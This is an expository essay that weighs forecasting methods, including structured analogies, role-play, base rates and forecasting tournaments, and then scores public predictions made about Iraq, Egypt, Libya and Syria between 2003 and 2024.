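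Armstrong cited the 60 percent figure without these qualifications in an article for Wharton's magazine that discussed the conflict in Libya. He recommended structured analogies to political leaders and said the method was 60 percent accurate, against 32 percent for experts on their own. That compares about the best quarter of the structured forecasts with all of the unaided ones. A fair comparison includes all the forecasts from both methods, which gives 46 percent for structured analogies and 32 percent for unaided experts.

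A closest analogy that is right 46 percent of the time can improve a forecast a little if the forecaster treats it as evidence, but makes the forecast much worse if the forecaster treats its outcome as certain. The Brier score for a forecast with several possible outcomes adds up the squared errors for all of them, so it runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, and lower scores are better. With three outcomes, a forecaster who gives each a one-third chance always scores 0.67. One who puts 100 percent on the analogy's outcome scores 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, for an average of 1.08. Putting 46 percent on that outcome and 27 percent on each of the others would average about 0.64.

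### Role-play

Acting out a conflict has done better than analogy in similar tests. In simulated interaction, people play the parties to a conflict and interact as the real parties might, and the decision they reach serves as the forecast. Armstrong reports that this method was right 62 percent of the time. The role players were students, and altogether 492 participants produced 105 forecasts for eight conflicts. Game theorists who studied the same kind of material were right only about a third of the time. Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement for Forecasting*, added three conflicts of types that game theorists preferred, in case the earlier selection had put them at a disadvantage.

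Imagining the other side's position does not seem to be enough. Armstrong describes a test in which naval postgraduate students tried it for nine conflicts. Their forecasts were right 31 percent of the time, when guessing would have been right 28 percent of the time. Role-play seems to help because real people respond to each other's moves. It suits a negotiation between two or three parties with a decision at the end. But a country after a revolution may have dozens of armed groups and several foreign backers, and nobody can say in advance who will still matter three years later.

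### Later tests of structured analogies

Before Green and Armstrong's work, the political scientist Philip Schrodt looked for evidence on how forecasts from analogy compare with other methods in foreign policy conflicts, and found none. Later researchers have tested simplified versions of the procedure, but on quite different subjects.

*Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014) tested forecasts about two government programmes in a European Union country. One gave students up to €400 towards a laptop, and the other trained parents in internet safety. Twenty experts forecast outcomes such as how many people would take part without any aid, and another 20 listed and rated analogies before forecasting. Using analogies improved accuracy by 8.4 percent. The experts in the second group made the final forecasts themselves, which removes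 one of the procedure's main safeguards, and they recalled only about one analogy each on average.

Accuracy improved far more when experts discussed their analogies. Five other experts met for three hours in a restaurant, shared their analogies and agreed on forecasts that were 54.4 percent more accurate than the unaided ones. Only one group did this, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the method and how much from the five people using it. Green and Armstrong had found no benefit from collaboration, but they let the experts decide how to collaborate.

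In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami asked 55 people with some relevant knowledge to forecast the results of a disguised space mission. Analogies again beat unaided judgment, and pooling them in groups helped further. They also cite a later review by Armstrong and Green, who found that structured analogies reduced error by an average of 40 percent across ten comparisons from three studies, compared with 21 percent in the original test of eight conflicts.

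These results make it more likely that listing several source cases helps in general, but they are weak evidence that it helps in forecasting wars. Similar subsidies elsewhere are a reasonable guide to the take-up of a laptop subsidy, because take-up depends on many separate choices by students. A civil war can begin because one commander refuses to give up his weapons, so similar cases are probably a weaker guide to whether one will start.

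### Experts against past frequencies

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is a much larger test of whether detailed knowledge of a country improves forecasts. According to Armstrong, Tetlock collected 82,361 forecasts from 284 political and economic experts over 20 years. Most of the forecasts were about events one, three or five years ahead. In Armstrong's summary, the experts did no better than novices.

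Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues write in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. The experts did struggle to outperform people from other fields, and to beat simple extrapolation from base rates when forecasting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. But the project did not show that they were as bad as chimpanzees throwing darts, a comparison that became popular after the book appeared.

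The study did not test analogies, but it is relevant to them because specialists have the most past cases to draw on and know the case being forecast best, yet they often did no better than a forecaster who knew only how frequently such events happen. A specialist on Syria, for example, might know every faction and still estimate the chance of war less accurately than someone who looked up a base rate.

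### An hour of training

The Good Judgment Project tested whether training people to use reference classes, which it called comparison classes, made them better forecasters. Between 2011 and 2015, its volunteers answered 100 to 150 questions a year, such as whether a no-fly zone would come into force in Syria by a certain date. The project randomly assigned some of them to a course that took less than an hour and covered reference classes, statistical models and common biases.

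Forecasters who took the course had better Brier scores than those who did not, by 10 percent in the first year, 12 percent in the second, 6 percent in the third, and 7 percent in the fourth. A 10 percent improvement would lower a score from 0.20 to 0.18. The figures include only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year. If training affected who attempted that many, the two groups would be somewhat less comparable than random assignment had made them.

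It's harder to say how much of the gain came from base rates. In the first year, another group took a course that taught them to question their assumptions and think through best and worst cases. The course wasn't built around past frequencies, but these forecasters improved by 11 percent, as much as those who had learned about comparison classes. Perhaps almost any lesson that makes people slow down and doubt their first answer improves forecasts by about 10 percent.

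In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which lessons they had used. Forecasts were more accurate when people ticked the box for comparison classes. Using the political science lessons, such as those on powerful actors and international institutions, was not associated with greater accuracy. Forecasters who reported doing a post-mortem did worse than others, probably because people examine a forecast after it has gone wrong. Comparison classes may not explain the greater accuracy either, because people may tick a box for reasons that have little to do with why a forecast succeeded.

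### Finding comparison classes in written explanations

In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues thought the ticked boxes were far from decisive and examined what forecasters had written. One question in a 2019 tournament was whether North Korea would test a medium-range or longer-range ballistic missile that summer. One forecaster reasoned that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths to get attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017. Karvetski and colleagues treat the first answer as an inside view and the second as an outside view.

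The researchers could not read tens of thousands of explanations, so they trained a computer program to recognize comparison classes. For each of 100 questions, they picked one explanation with a comparison class and one without. From these examples, a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, learned which words distinguish the two kinds. The most useful words included "year", "last", "past", "average" and "between". The program then scored every other explanation from zero to one on how likely it was to contain a comparison class.

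People who used comparison classes more often tended to be more accurate. Among 485 paid forecasters in the 2019 tournament, the correlation between their average score for using comparison classes and their accuracy was .18. In the Good Judgment Project's data, with 1,948 yearly records, it was .32. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in accuracy associated with using comparison classes, which was about 3 percent in the tournament and 10 percent in the Good Judgment Project.

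The modest correlation of .18 between using comparison classes and accuracy may partly reflect effort. Longer explanations were more likely to contain a comparison class, with a correlation above .70, and people who wrote more were also somewhat more accurate. Karvetski and colleagues found that comparison classes predicted accuracy better than length did, but holding length constant would reduce the .18 to roughly .14. Cleverer or better-informed people may also mention past frequencies more often, and might have forecast just as well without them.

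The project's experiments also give reason to doubt that comparison classes were the main cause of the improvement in accuracy. Working in a team improved accuracy twice as much as training did, even though both raised the comparison-class score by about 0.02. To find out what comparison classes contribute, researchers would have to teach them to one randomly chosen group and give another an equally long lesson on something else.

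Another weakness of the measure is that the program probably gives high scores to some single analogies as well as to base rates. The remark about North Korea's last launch refers to one earlier event and does not count the launches over a period. A comparison of Syria with Libya could just as naturally use words such as "last", "past" and "year". The correlations therefore support paying attention to the past more clearly than they support counting many cases instead of choosing one.

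### Intelligence reports against a crowd

Intelligence analysts usually write the official forecasts about unstable countries, explaining what is driving events and then describing the likely results in words. American intelligence agencies also run an internal prediction market, where staff bet points on events and the price serves as a probability. Researchers compared the market with the analysts' written forecasts on 99 questions taken from 41 well-regarded reports published between October 2012 and May 2014. Because the reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence", five experienced analysts read them and estimated the implied probabilities.

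The market was more accurate. Its probabilities were off by 30 percentage points on average, and those inferred from the reports were off by 42. The market's more recent information could not explain the whole difference, because the reports were still less accurate when readers updated the implied probabilities for later events. The readers often disagreed about what a report meant. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two of them answered, their estimates differed by 50 points or more.

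Both methods overestimated how likely events were. Only eight of the 24 events that the reports seemed to put at around 70 percent occurred, and the market did no better, with four out of 15. An analyst with a vivid historical case in mind might make the same mistake, but nobody recorded whether the reports' authors or the market's users had reasoned from analogies.

The reports' explanations may have been more useful than their forecasts. Readers also gave their own probabilities before and after reading. In 37 instances they moved away from what the report implied, and in 32 of these they became more accurate. They seem to have learned something from the report's account of causes that led them to a different conclusion. An analogy could help in the same way, for example by drawing attention to unpaid militias, even if the source case is a bad guide to the outcome.

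### From a hundred days to five years

Tournament questions have to close soon enough for organizers to score them. Those in the 2019 tournament stayed open for an average of 97 days, and few questions in any of the tournaments lasted much more than a year. Violence after a revolution can begin later than that, as Sudan's war did, four years after Bashir fell.

The difference matters because almost any war is unlikely in a given 97 days. If the risk is constant, a 25 percent chance of civil war within five years amounts to about 1.5 percent in 97 days. Suppose a forecaster remembers wars four times as readily as peaceful transitions and so multiplies the odds of war by four. Over 97 days, the forecast rises from 1.5 to 6 percent, which worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.002. Over five years, it rises from 25 to 57 percent, which worsens the score by 0.10. This bias would therefore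 barely change a forecaster's tournament score, even though it would badly mislead a government planning for the next five years.

Forecasters can also revise their answers to short-term questions. The Good Judgment Project averaged each forecaster's score over all the days a question was open, so those who followed the news closely could make up for a poor first forecast. Updating well is valuable after a revolution too, but a minister deciding in the first month whether to send refugees home needs an accurate initial forecast.

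Tetlock and colleagues provide some of the few scored long-range forecasts. In 1997, 34 people estimated how likely particular countries were to break up or have their borders redrawn within 5, 10 and 25 years. Nine counted as experts because they had written on secession, civil war or border disputes. By 2022, nine of the 40 possible changes had occurred, including the secession of South Sudan and changes to the borders between Russia and Ukraine and between Serbia and Kosovo.

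On borders, experts had an average Brier score of 0.097 and non-experts 0.092, too small a difference to mean anything. Both groups beat the 0.128 that a forecaster would have scored by giving every case the base rate, even though Tetlock and colleagues calculated that rate from the actual outcomes. On the spread of nuclear weapons, experts did clearly better than non-experts. Technical knowledge about reactors and enrichment may be a better guide to the future than knowledge about separatist movements.

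The base rate was easier to beat here than in *Expert Political Judgment*, where experts had trouble beating base rates, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The list included both the Russia-Ukraine border and the China-Vietnam border, and a single rate for all the borders ignores differences that an attentive newspaper reader could see. A base rate for all fallen rulers has the same defect. The people who beat the average rate had to separate riskier cases from safer ones. Source cases may have helped them do this, but the researchers did not ask.

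The study was small, and the forecasts were hurried. Participants answered dozens of questions in an hour or two, on a scale with steps of ten percentage points. Across all questions, including those on nuclear weapons, 65 percent of their answers were zero. They also underestimated how much borders would change in the first five years, the opposite of the error in the intelligence reports. A government therefore could not safely apply a single correction, such as always lowering an expert's estimate of war.

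A direct test of forecasts of violence after revolutions would need many cases in which a ruler fell, and would take a long time. For example, two forecasters might cover the same countries, where the true risk of civil war within five years is 25 percent. One always says 25 percent, and the other, misled by memorable disasters, always says 57 percent. It would take about 30 independent cases for the expected gap between their average Brier scores to reach twice its standard error. If the second forecaster said 35 percent instead, it would take about 300.

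## What did analysts predict for Iraq, Egypt, Libya and Syria between 2003 and 2014, and what happened?

Too few rulers fell between 2003 and 2014 to test properly how well analogy predicts what follows. But officials and commentators publicly compared Iraq, Egypt, Libya and Syria with past events, so we can check what they said against what happened. Some described the past event incorrectly. Others described it correctly but missed a difference that affected the outcome, or expected the right outcome years too early.

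### Iraq in 2003

On 26 February 2003, three weeks before the invasion of Iraq, President George W. Bush said that people who thought Iraq incapable of sustaining democratic values were mistaken, just as many had once been mistaken about Japan and Germany.

Bush was right that West Germany and Japan became stable democracies after the Allies occupied them. Those two successes show that occupation can lead to democracy, but not that another success is likely, because that depends on how many occupations failed. American troops had also occupied Haiti and Nicaragua for much of the early twentieth century, and dictators later ruled both.

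The occupation of Japan was a poor model for Iraq, as John Dower, a leading historian of that occupation, warned before the invasion. Japan's emperor had told his people to accept defeat, and Japanese officials went on running the country under American orders. Iraq had no equivalent figure, and looters stripped its ministries within days of Saddam Hussein's fall.

The day after Bush's speech, Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, used a different source case in responding to General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff. Shinseki had just told senators that postwar Iraq would probably require "several hundred thousand soldiers". He had commanded peacekeepers in Bosnia, according to a news report archived by Global Policy Forum. NATO sent about 60,000 troops there at the end of 1995, roughly 15 for every 1,000 people, and the same ratio in Iraq would have meant about 375,000.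 That is consistent with Shinseki's estimate, though he may not have reached it this way.

Wolfowitz called such figures "wildly off the mark". According to the transcript in Leading to War's *House Budget Committee Hearing* (2003), he told Congress to look at northern Iraq, which had been outside Saddam's control since 1991 and which, he said, had remained "reasonably stable" for twelve years without any American forces on the ground. This was misleading, because the two main Kurdish parties fought a civil war there from 1994 to 1998 that killed several thousand people, and in 1996 one of them invited Saddam's army to help it capture the city of Erbil. The analogy was also weak, because by 2003 the Kurdish parties had their own armies and administrations and a common enemy in Baghdad, none of which the rest of Iraq would have once Saddam had gone.

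Wolfowitz also expected Iraq to need fewer peacekeepers than the Balkans. He said Iraq had no record of ethnic militias fighting one another as they had in Bosnia, because the regime had killed people of every group. But someone could have said much the same of Bosnia early in 1992, when it had not had a war since 1945. Wolfowitz was comparing Iraq before its government fell with Bosnia after its war, so the comparison could not show that Iraq was safer.

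Wolfowitz went on to say, "We simply cannot predict", and admitted that he had no idea what ethnic strife might appear. The number of troops needed depends heavily on how much strife there is, so he had little basis for ruling out several hundred thousand.

In April 2004, according to the Center for American Progress, the United States had 138,000 troops in Iraq, after extending the tours of about 20,000 who were due to leave. By 2006 Sunni and Shia armed groups were fighting a civil war, and the United Nations counted more than 34,000 civilian deaths that year. This violence is evidence against Wolfowitz's reasons for expecting an easier occupation. It does not prove that Shinseki was right, because the United States never sent several hundred thousand troops and nobody knows whether they would have prevented the civil war.

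Another of Wolfowitz's forecasts failed more clearly. In May 2003 he told senators that Iraq could be a model for the Middle East and that success there would continue to demoralize extremists (Wolfowitz, 2003, *From Deputy Secretary of Defense Wolfowitz's Prepared Testimony*). In October 2004 a jihadist group in Iraq joined al-Qaeda, and it later grew into the Islamic State.

Some of the best warnings about Iraq came from people who compared several past occupations. In February 2003, Conrad Crane and Andrew Terrill of the US Army War College reviewed cases including Japan, Panama and Haiti. They warned that the United States could win the war and lose the peace, and advised against breaking up the Iraqi army. Like most people who made predictions about Iraq, they did not say how likely a civil war was.

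Downes's base rate for imposed regime changes would not have settled the argument, even if it had existed in 2003. An analyst who used it to give Iraq a 40 percent chance of civil war would have received a Brier score of 0.36, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent. The base rate would still have helped with planning, because a 40 percent risk of civil war is reason enough to prepare for one.

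### Egypt in 2011

Mass protests against Hosni Mubarak began on 25 January 2011, and he resigned on 11 February. American commentators quickly compared Egypt with Iran, where clerics took control of a popular revolution in 1979. Leslie Gelb, a former president of the Council on Foreign Relations, warned that if the Muslim Brotherhood, Egypt's largest Islamist movement, took power, it would be "almost impossible for the people to take it back". Carothers (2011), in *Egypt and Indonesia*, quoted Gelb's warning and instead compared Egypt with Indonesia, which became a democracy after the dictator Suharto fell in 1998. On 6 February the Los Angeles Times' *Cairo is not Tehran* (2011) called a repeat of Iran's revolution "Not likely".

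The White House consulted many more cases. Kompas' *Us studies global revolt for egypt lessons* (2011) reported that senior officials were studying scores of revolutions and transitions in Asia, Europe and South America. They were looking for trends that might help Egypt move to democracy in an orderly way, not using the cases as a reference class. They found Indonesia, Chile and South Korea most apt, but all three had become democracies and so couldn't show how often transitions fail.

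Barack Obama had also lived in Indonesia for four years as a boy, as SBS's *US studies global revolt for Egypt lessons* noted, so it was the kind of case that Jervis expected to strongly influence a leader. New Statesman (2011) noted that Washington reportedly wanted Mubarak to hand over to his vice-president, as Suharto had done, but called the comparison optimistic. Mubarak handed power to the generals instead.

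The Brotherhood's candidate, Mohamed Morsi, won the presidency in June 2012. The army removed him on 3 July 2013 after huge protests, and the following month security forces killed more than 800 people while clearing a protest camp in Cairo.

The analogy with Iran failed because the army's position after the revolution was different in Egypt. Iran's army declared itself neutral in February 1979, and the new rulers purged it and built a rival force, the Revolutionary Guards. Egypt's army stayed intact, and the Brotherhood never controlled it. Gelb's forecast was conditional, and the condition was only partly met, since the Brotherhood held office without controlling the state. But the Brotherhood proved very easy to remove from power.

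Indonesia was a poor match for a similar reason, because its generals gradually withdrew from politics while Egypt's did not. Anyone who cited it as a peaceful transition was also wrong about Indonesia itself, where communal fighting killed roughly 10,000 people in the years after Suharto fell, mostly on the outer islands.

In *What Egypt's unrest teaches us about (political) risk analysis*, Bishop answered "neither" to a newspaper columnist's question, "Tehran 1979 or Berlin 1989?" He noted that some people expected the Brotherhood to become like Turkey's governing AKP, a party with Islamist roots and a reputation for moderation. He also listed Turkey's military interventions of 1960, 1971, 1980 and 1997 to show that generals in the region often took power.

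Turkey's 1997 military intervention turned out to be a better guide to Egypt than the AKP was. That year the generals forced out an elected Islamist prime minister after about twelve months in office, which is how long Morsi lasted. Whether the comparison with Turkey led to a hopeful forecast or an accurate one therefore depended on which period of Turkish history people had in mind. Bishop used the list to argue that Mubarak's fall should not have seemed so extraordinary, not to forecast a coup against the Brotherhood.

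By the middle of 2012, bloodshed in Libya, Syria and Yemen had also contradicted the neat comparison with the nearly bloodless collapse of communism in Eastern Europe, as Almond (2012) observed in *The Arab Spring*. He put the dead at more than 600 in Egypt, more than 10,000 in Syria and as many as 30,000 in Libya. The fall of communism was itself less peaceful than people remembered if it includes the break-up of Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union, with wars in Bosnia, Croatia, Georgia and Tajikistan.

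Almond thought the European revolutions of 1848 might be another useful comparison, because many of the old rulers returned in 1849. That fits Egypt quite well, though he did not say which Arab country would have a restoration or when. He also described an older analogy that failed, from 1917, when the leaders of Russia's Provisional Government expected their people to rally against foreign enemies as the French had in 1792, but most Russians wanted the war to end.

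After Morsi's fall, some commentators compared Egypt to Algeria, where a long civil war followed the cancellation of elections in 1992. The comparison correctly pointed to more violence but greatly overstated its scale. Jihadist attacks in Sinai intensified and killed thousands of people over the next several years, but the insurgency stayed mostly in one thinly populated region. The Algerian war may have killed 150,000 people.

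### Libya from 2011

The debate over Libya was about whether to intervene, and both sides had historical analogies. In *Interacting Interests*, Blomdahl (2018) describes a split inside the Obama administration in March 2011, as Muammar Gaddafi's forces advanced on the rebel city of Benghazi. Susan Rice, the ambassador to the United Nations, and Samantha Power, a White House adviser, were determined to prevent another Bosnia or Rwanda. Robert Gates, the defense secretary, was among those wary of another military commitment while American troops were still in Iraq and Afghanistan. On 2 March he told senators that even a no-fly zone would begin with an attack on Libya's air defenses.

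On 15 March 2011 Obama asked whether a no-fly zone would save Benghazi, and Admiral Mike Mullen, the top US military officer, said it would not. Obama chose air strikes on Gaddafi's forces and ruled out ground troops. By the end of the month, Telos' *The Libyan Intervention in the Rear View Mirror* (2011) discussed whether people would remember Libya as another Rwanda (a shameful failure to act), another Somalia (a damaging, badly handled intervention) or something else.

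Supporters of intervention in Libya cited Rwanda to warn of what Gaddafi might do to Benghazi if nobody stopped him, while opponents cited Iraq and Somalia to warn of what could follow an intervention. Both warnings could have been right, since they concerned different outcomes. Nobody can check the forecast of a massacre, because the bombing halted Gaddafi's troops before they took the city.

People who cited Bosnia to argue for air strikes on Libya tended to leave out what followed the bombing there. NATO bombed Bosnian Serb forces in 1995 and then sent 60,000 troops to enforce the peace. Libya received no comparable force. Some of the reluctance to send one came from the Iraq war, which many people took as a lesson against occupying Arab countries. They could equally have taken it as a lesson against removing a ruler without planning for what came next. Obama seems to have drawn this second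 lesson later. Humanity in Action quotes him as saying that he had underestimated the need to "come in full force" once Gaddafi had gone.

The intervention in Libya had few close precedents. Chivvis counts it as America's seventh significant military intervention since the Cold War, after Somalia, Haiti, Bosnia, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Only in Afghanistan and Iraq had the United States overthrown a national government by force, and a long insurgency had followed in both. Under a uniform prior, two insurgencies in two cases give an estimated probability of 75 percent, with an interval from 29 to 99 percent. This was a serious but very imprecise warning. The other four interventions had different aims, so they could add little precision.

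A new war began in Libya in 2014, and jihadists exploited it. The Islamic State took the coastal city of Sirte in 2015 and held it until December 2016. *Ten Myths About the 2011 Intervention in Libya* (2016) describes the group's January 2016 attack on a police training camp in Zliten as the bloodiest since Gaddafi's fall. Chatham House's *Will Saddam Haftar be Libya’s next president?* (2026) warned that a presidential bid by Saddam Haftar, son of the eastern commander Khalifa Haftar, could restart the fighting.

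In September 2016 the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee published an inquiry into Britain's part in the intervention in Libya. DW's *David Cameron blamed for flawed Libya intervention* (2016) reported that the inquiry found the government had relied on "erroneous assumptions" and flawed intelligence. The committee also doubted that the evidence available in 2011 had supported the fear of a massacre in Benghazi. It concluded that it should have been clear at the time that militant groups might try to exploit the rebellion, because Libyans were known to have fought with al-Qaeda in Afghanistan and joined the insurgency in Iraq.

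The evidence for this was good. In 2007 American troops in Iraq captured records of foreign fighters who had joined al-Qaeda's branch there. About 19 percent of those whose nationality was listed were Libyan, and only Saudi Arabia had supplied more. These records were better evidence of the danger in Libya than a comparison with Somalia, because they described the people who might take up arms.

But the committee's claim is modest. Jihadists tried to benefit in every Arab country whose ruler fell in 2011 or early 2012, so a forecast that they would try in Libya was almost certain to come true. It would have been much harder to foresee that they would hold a city four years later under the name of an organization that did not yet exist in that form. The Independent's *Are our MPs really saying we should have left the citizens* called the report "another classic example of the wisdom of hindsight"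 and stressed the immediate danger to Benghazi. That criticism is strong against the claim that the fear of a massacre was unfounded, but much weaker against the finding on extremists, since the records were already four years old when the bombing began.

### Assad's expected fall

On 18 August 2011, five months into Syria's uprising, Obama said the time had come for Bashar al-Assad to step aside. Engelsberg Ideas' *Why Assad’s fall took the world by surprise* argues that Obama assumed Assad's collapse was inevitable, especially after the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt fell. In December Frederic Hof, the State Department's envoy for Syria, called Assad "the equivalent of a dead man walking" and said the only real question was how many steps remained.

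When Obama spoke, the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt had already lost power. Libya, Yemen and Bahrain had also had mass uprisings that year. Bahrain's king had suppressed the uprising there with help from Saudi troops, and neither Gaddafi nor Yemen's president had yet given up power. This record did not make a quick collapse in Syria inevitable, and people who thought only of Tunisia and Egypt were choosing cases by their outcome.

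A few analysts publicly disagreed and gave dates. On 29 January 2012, Barry Rubin predicted in PJ Media's *Why Syria’s Regime Is Surviving a Revolution* that the regime would probably still be in power on 31 December. One difference he saw from Tunisia and Egypt was that Syria's government was far more repressive than theirs had been. That spring Joshua Landis, a Syria specialist at the University of Oklahoma, asked whether Assad would last until 2013 and answered "Chances are he will", because no force yet existed that could bring him down. He contrasted his forecast with those of a Muslim Brotherhood leader, who gave Assad a few months, and an Israeli defence minister, who gave him weeks.

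Landis, in *Syria's Assad Regime Is Doomed, But Battle Will Be Long And Bloody*, expected the regime to fall eventually. He reasoned from the governments in the region that minorities had taken control of after the Second World War, of which the Assads' was the last one left. These cases suggested the outcome, but the timing depended on the balance of forces inside Syria. A year later, Middle East Policy's *Joshua Landis on Assad Regime* reported that he had extended his forecast to 2014.

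Assad was still president at the end of 2012, 2013 and 2014. Nobody stated probabilities, so we have to invent them to estimate how strongly this favours Landis and Rubin over their opponents. Suppose "months" meant an 80 percent chance that Assad would fall in any six-month period. His chance of surviving the whole year would then be 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. If "chances are" meant 65 percent, his survival was about 16 times as likely on Landis's view as on the other. This is strong evidence against the prediction of a quick fall, but it does not show who understood Syria better in the long run.

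The Institute for the Study of War's *The Assad Regime* correctly forecast that Assad was unlikely to regain all of Syria but would be able to keep fighting in 2013. *Can Assad's Syria Survive Revolution?* is harder to judge. In spring 2013 it described Syria as a failing state on the verge of disintegration. The government did lose control of much of the country, but it survived for more than eleven years afterwards.

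Anyone who had checked Hof's remark in 2017 would have called it wrong. Alexander Bick wrote in Engelsberg Ideas that many experts believed by then that Assad had definitively won, and that he too had assumed the conflict would end in Assad's favour. Assad fell in December 2024, thirteen years after Hof spoke. Hof was right that Assad would fall, but he gave no deadline, so his forecast could have gone unrefuted for as long as Assad lived.

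Foreign help was one reason for the delay, and people misjudged it by relying on another source case. Bick writes that few expected Moscow to risk sending forces to fight in Syria in 2015, because it had not mounted such an expedition since invading Afghanistan in 1979. Even after the forces arrived, American officials were slow to see the intervention's importance because they expected Russia to sink into a quagmire like their own.

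### The rise of the Islamic State

Attention to Assad's future also distracted people from the Islamic State, which captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities, in June 2014 and then declared a caliphate across parts of Iraq and Syria. Bick says that few if any analysts had anticipated the speed and scope of its advance. In an interview published that January, Obama had compared jihadists who had taken the Iraqi city of Fallujah to a junior varsity team, an American school's second-string players.

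In February 2014 Michael Flynn, the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, warned Congress that the Islamic State of Iraq and the Levant (ISIL) would probably try to take territory in Iraq and Syria that year. He based this forecast on the group's recent gains in Ramadi and Fallujah and its havens in Syria, not on a historical analogy. He did not say how much territory it would take, and the Iraqi army's sudden collapse in Mosul surprised people most.

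Reference classes of fallen rulers would not have helped analysts much in predicting the Islamic State's rise in 2014. Assad had not fallen, so Syria did not belong in any of them. Saddam had fallen eleven years earlier, so even a ten-year observation window for Iraq had ended. Most analogies also compare one country with another, whereas the Islamic State began in Iraq, expanded into Syria during the war there and returned to Iraq much stronger.

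One comparison did allow for war spreading across borders. In *On Syria, History Teaches Profound Skepticism*, Glenny (2013) compared Syria to the Thirty Years War, in which challenges by small states after 1618 drew in almost every major European power. He thought that Syria's war could draw in its region in the same way, beginning with Lebanon, and was confident that things were "about to get very nasty". Ten months later things did get very nasty, but in Iraq. The analogy was useful in suggesting that the war could spread, but it gave no reason to look for a jihadist state, and Glenny himself called it only a rough guide.

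### Who was right?

In June 2014, as the Islamic State advanced, the economist Bryan Caplan asked on Econlib who had made testable predictions about the overall effects of the Arab Spring, for example on democracy, economic growth or the number of deaths. He also asked whether anyone had bet on them. When he searched for "Arab Spring disaster" and "Arab Spring success", he found almost only explanations of events that had already happened.

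The statements below show the problem. They include some of the clearest predictions from these years, but none of them has a numerical probability.

| Prediction | Deadline | Stated confidence | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfowitz, February 2003: stabilizing Iraq would not need hundreds of thousands of American troops | None | "Reasonable confidence" | Civil war with far fewer troops, so the requirement is unknown |
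| Gelb, early 2011: the people could hardly take power back if the Brotherhood took control of Egypt | None | "Almost impossible" | The army removed it after a year in office |
| Hof, December 2011: Assad was finished | None | None | He fell thirteen years later |
| Rubin, January 2012: the regime would survive the year | 31 December 2012 | "Probably" | It survived |
| Landis, spring 2012: Assad would last until 2013 | Start of 2013 | "Chances are" | He did |
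| Glenny, August 2013: events would turn "very nasty" | None | "Confident" | War spread further in 2014 |

Both of the predictions with deadlines came true. Rubin and Landis each predicted that a ruler would still be in power at a date less than a year away, which is usually a safe prediction even in a crisis. They deserve credit for making it when so many others disagreed, but because both predictions were about the same ruler in the same year, they count for little more than one correct prediction.

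Forecasters who give no probabilities can easily claim success after the event. Pessimists can point to Libya and Syria, and optimists could point to Tunisia, at least until its president seized wide powers in 2021. Some pessimists feared that Egypt would become a second Iran. It came under military rule instead, but they could still say that they had expected the revolution to end badly. Officials may also have good reasons to avoid numbers. Wolfowitz told Congress that a published estimate would become part of American policy, at a time when Iraqis wanted to hear both that the Americans would stay to help and that they would soon leave.

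Several of Caplan's readers named people who had been right, including the economist Casey Mulligan, for his predictions about Libya and Egypt, and a columnist who had apparently foreseen in August 2012 that Egypt's army would replace the Brotherhood. Some of these people may have had real insight, but they were selected for being right. Nobody had listed everyone who made predictions in 2011, so there was no way to tell how many had failed. If 32 commentators had each forecast war or peace in five countries by tossing a coin for each country, the chance that at least one got all five right would be 64 percent.

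One reader listed his wrong predictions as well as his right ones, so his record can be scored, though it doesn't show that he is a good forecaster. He had predicted that Japan would have nuclear weapons by 2010, and that Iraq, if invaded, would look a mess after five years but fine after ten. He had also predicted that the Arab Spring countries would be democracies within five years, but by 2016 only Tunisia was.

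Participants in forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015 gave dated probabilities, including on whether Assad would still be in office a few months later. Published accounts mostly average the scores over hundreds of questions on many subjects, so they don't show how well people forecast the aftermath of the Arab uprisings. The Good Judgment Project has released its individual forecasts, so researchers could calculate this for the questions it asked.

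Even then, the scores would mostly reward good timing. Another of Caplan's readers pointed out that when events take too long, someone who is right about their direction can lose to someone who is wrong, because the deadline comes first. If a tournament had asked every three months from 2012 to 2014 whether Assad would fall in the next three, a forecaster who always said 5 percent would have had a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0025 on each of the twelve questions. The score would have been the same whether the forecaster expected Assad to win the war or to lose it in 2024.

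Tournaments can also score only the questions their organizers think to ask. A question in 2013 about whether jihadists would capture Mosul would have been very informative, but to write it, the organizers would have had to imagine an event that few analysts foresaw.

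## What did past cases suggest for Syria after Assad's fall and for Iran in 2026?

Dated probability forecasts were hard to find for the Arab Spring, but forecasting websites were collecting them by the time Syrian rebels captured Aleppo at the end of November 2024. Users of these sites forecast how long Assad would last, how many people would die and whether the civil war would continue without him. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, traders were already betting on whether the Iranian regime would fall.

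### Whether Assad would survive December

Metaculus' *Will Bashar al-Assad be President of Syria on December 31, 2024?* (2024) was open to forecasters from 5 to 6 December. The combined forecast of the 29 participants gave him a 70 percent chance of staying in office. He fled on 8 December, so the forecast's Brier score was 0.49. The middle half of the forecasters gave answers between 50 and 82 percent, which would have scored from 0.25 to 0.67.

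*When will Bashar Al-Assad flee Syria or cease to be its president?* (rjfmgy, 2024), a question on Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site, offered four possible periods. The crowd's final forecast gave 80 percent to the correct one, before 2 April 2025. Treated as a yes-or-no forecast for that date, it scored 0.04. The difference from Metaculus reflects timing as much as skill. The Good Judgment Open forecast was made a day or two later, when rebels were taking a city almost every day, and it allowed nearly four months for Assad to fall instead of under four weeks. It still gave a 12 percent chance that he would last until December 2025.

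Specialists were surprised too. Chatham House's *What next for Syria, Assad and HTS?* (2024) attributed the army's weakness partly to the loss of its allies, since war in Lebanon had devastated Hezbollah and Russia had moved fighters to Ukraine. But it said observers had expected the army to resist more even without them.

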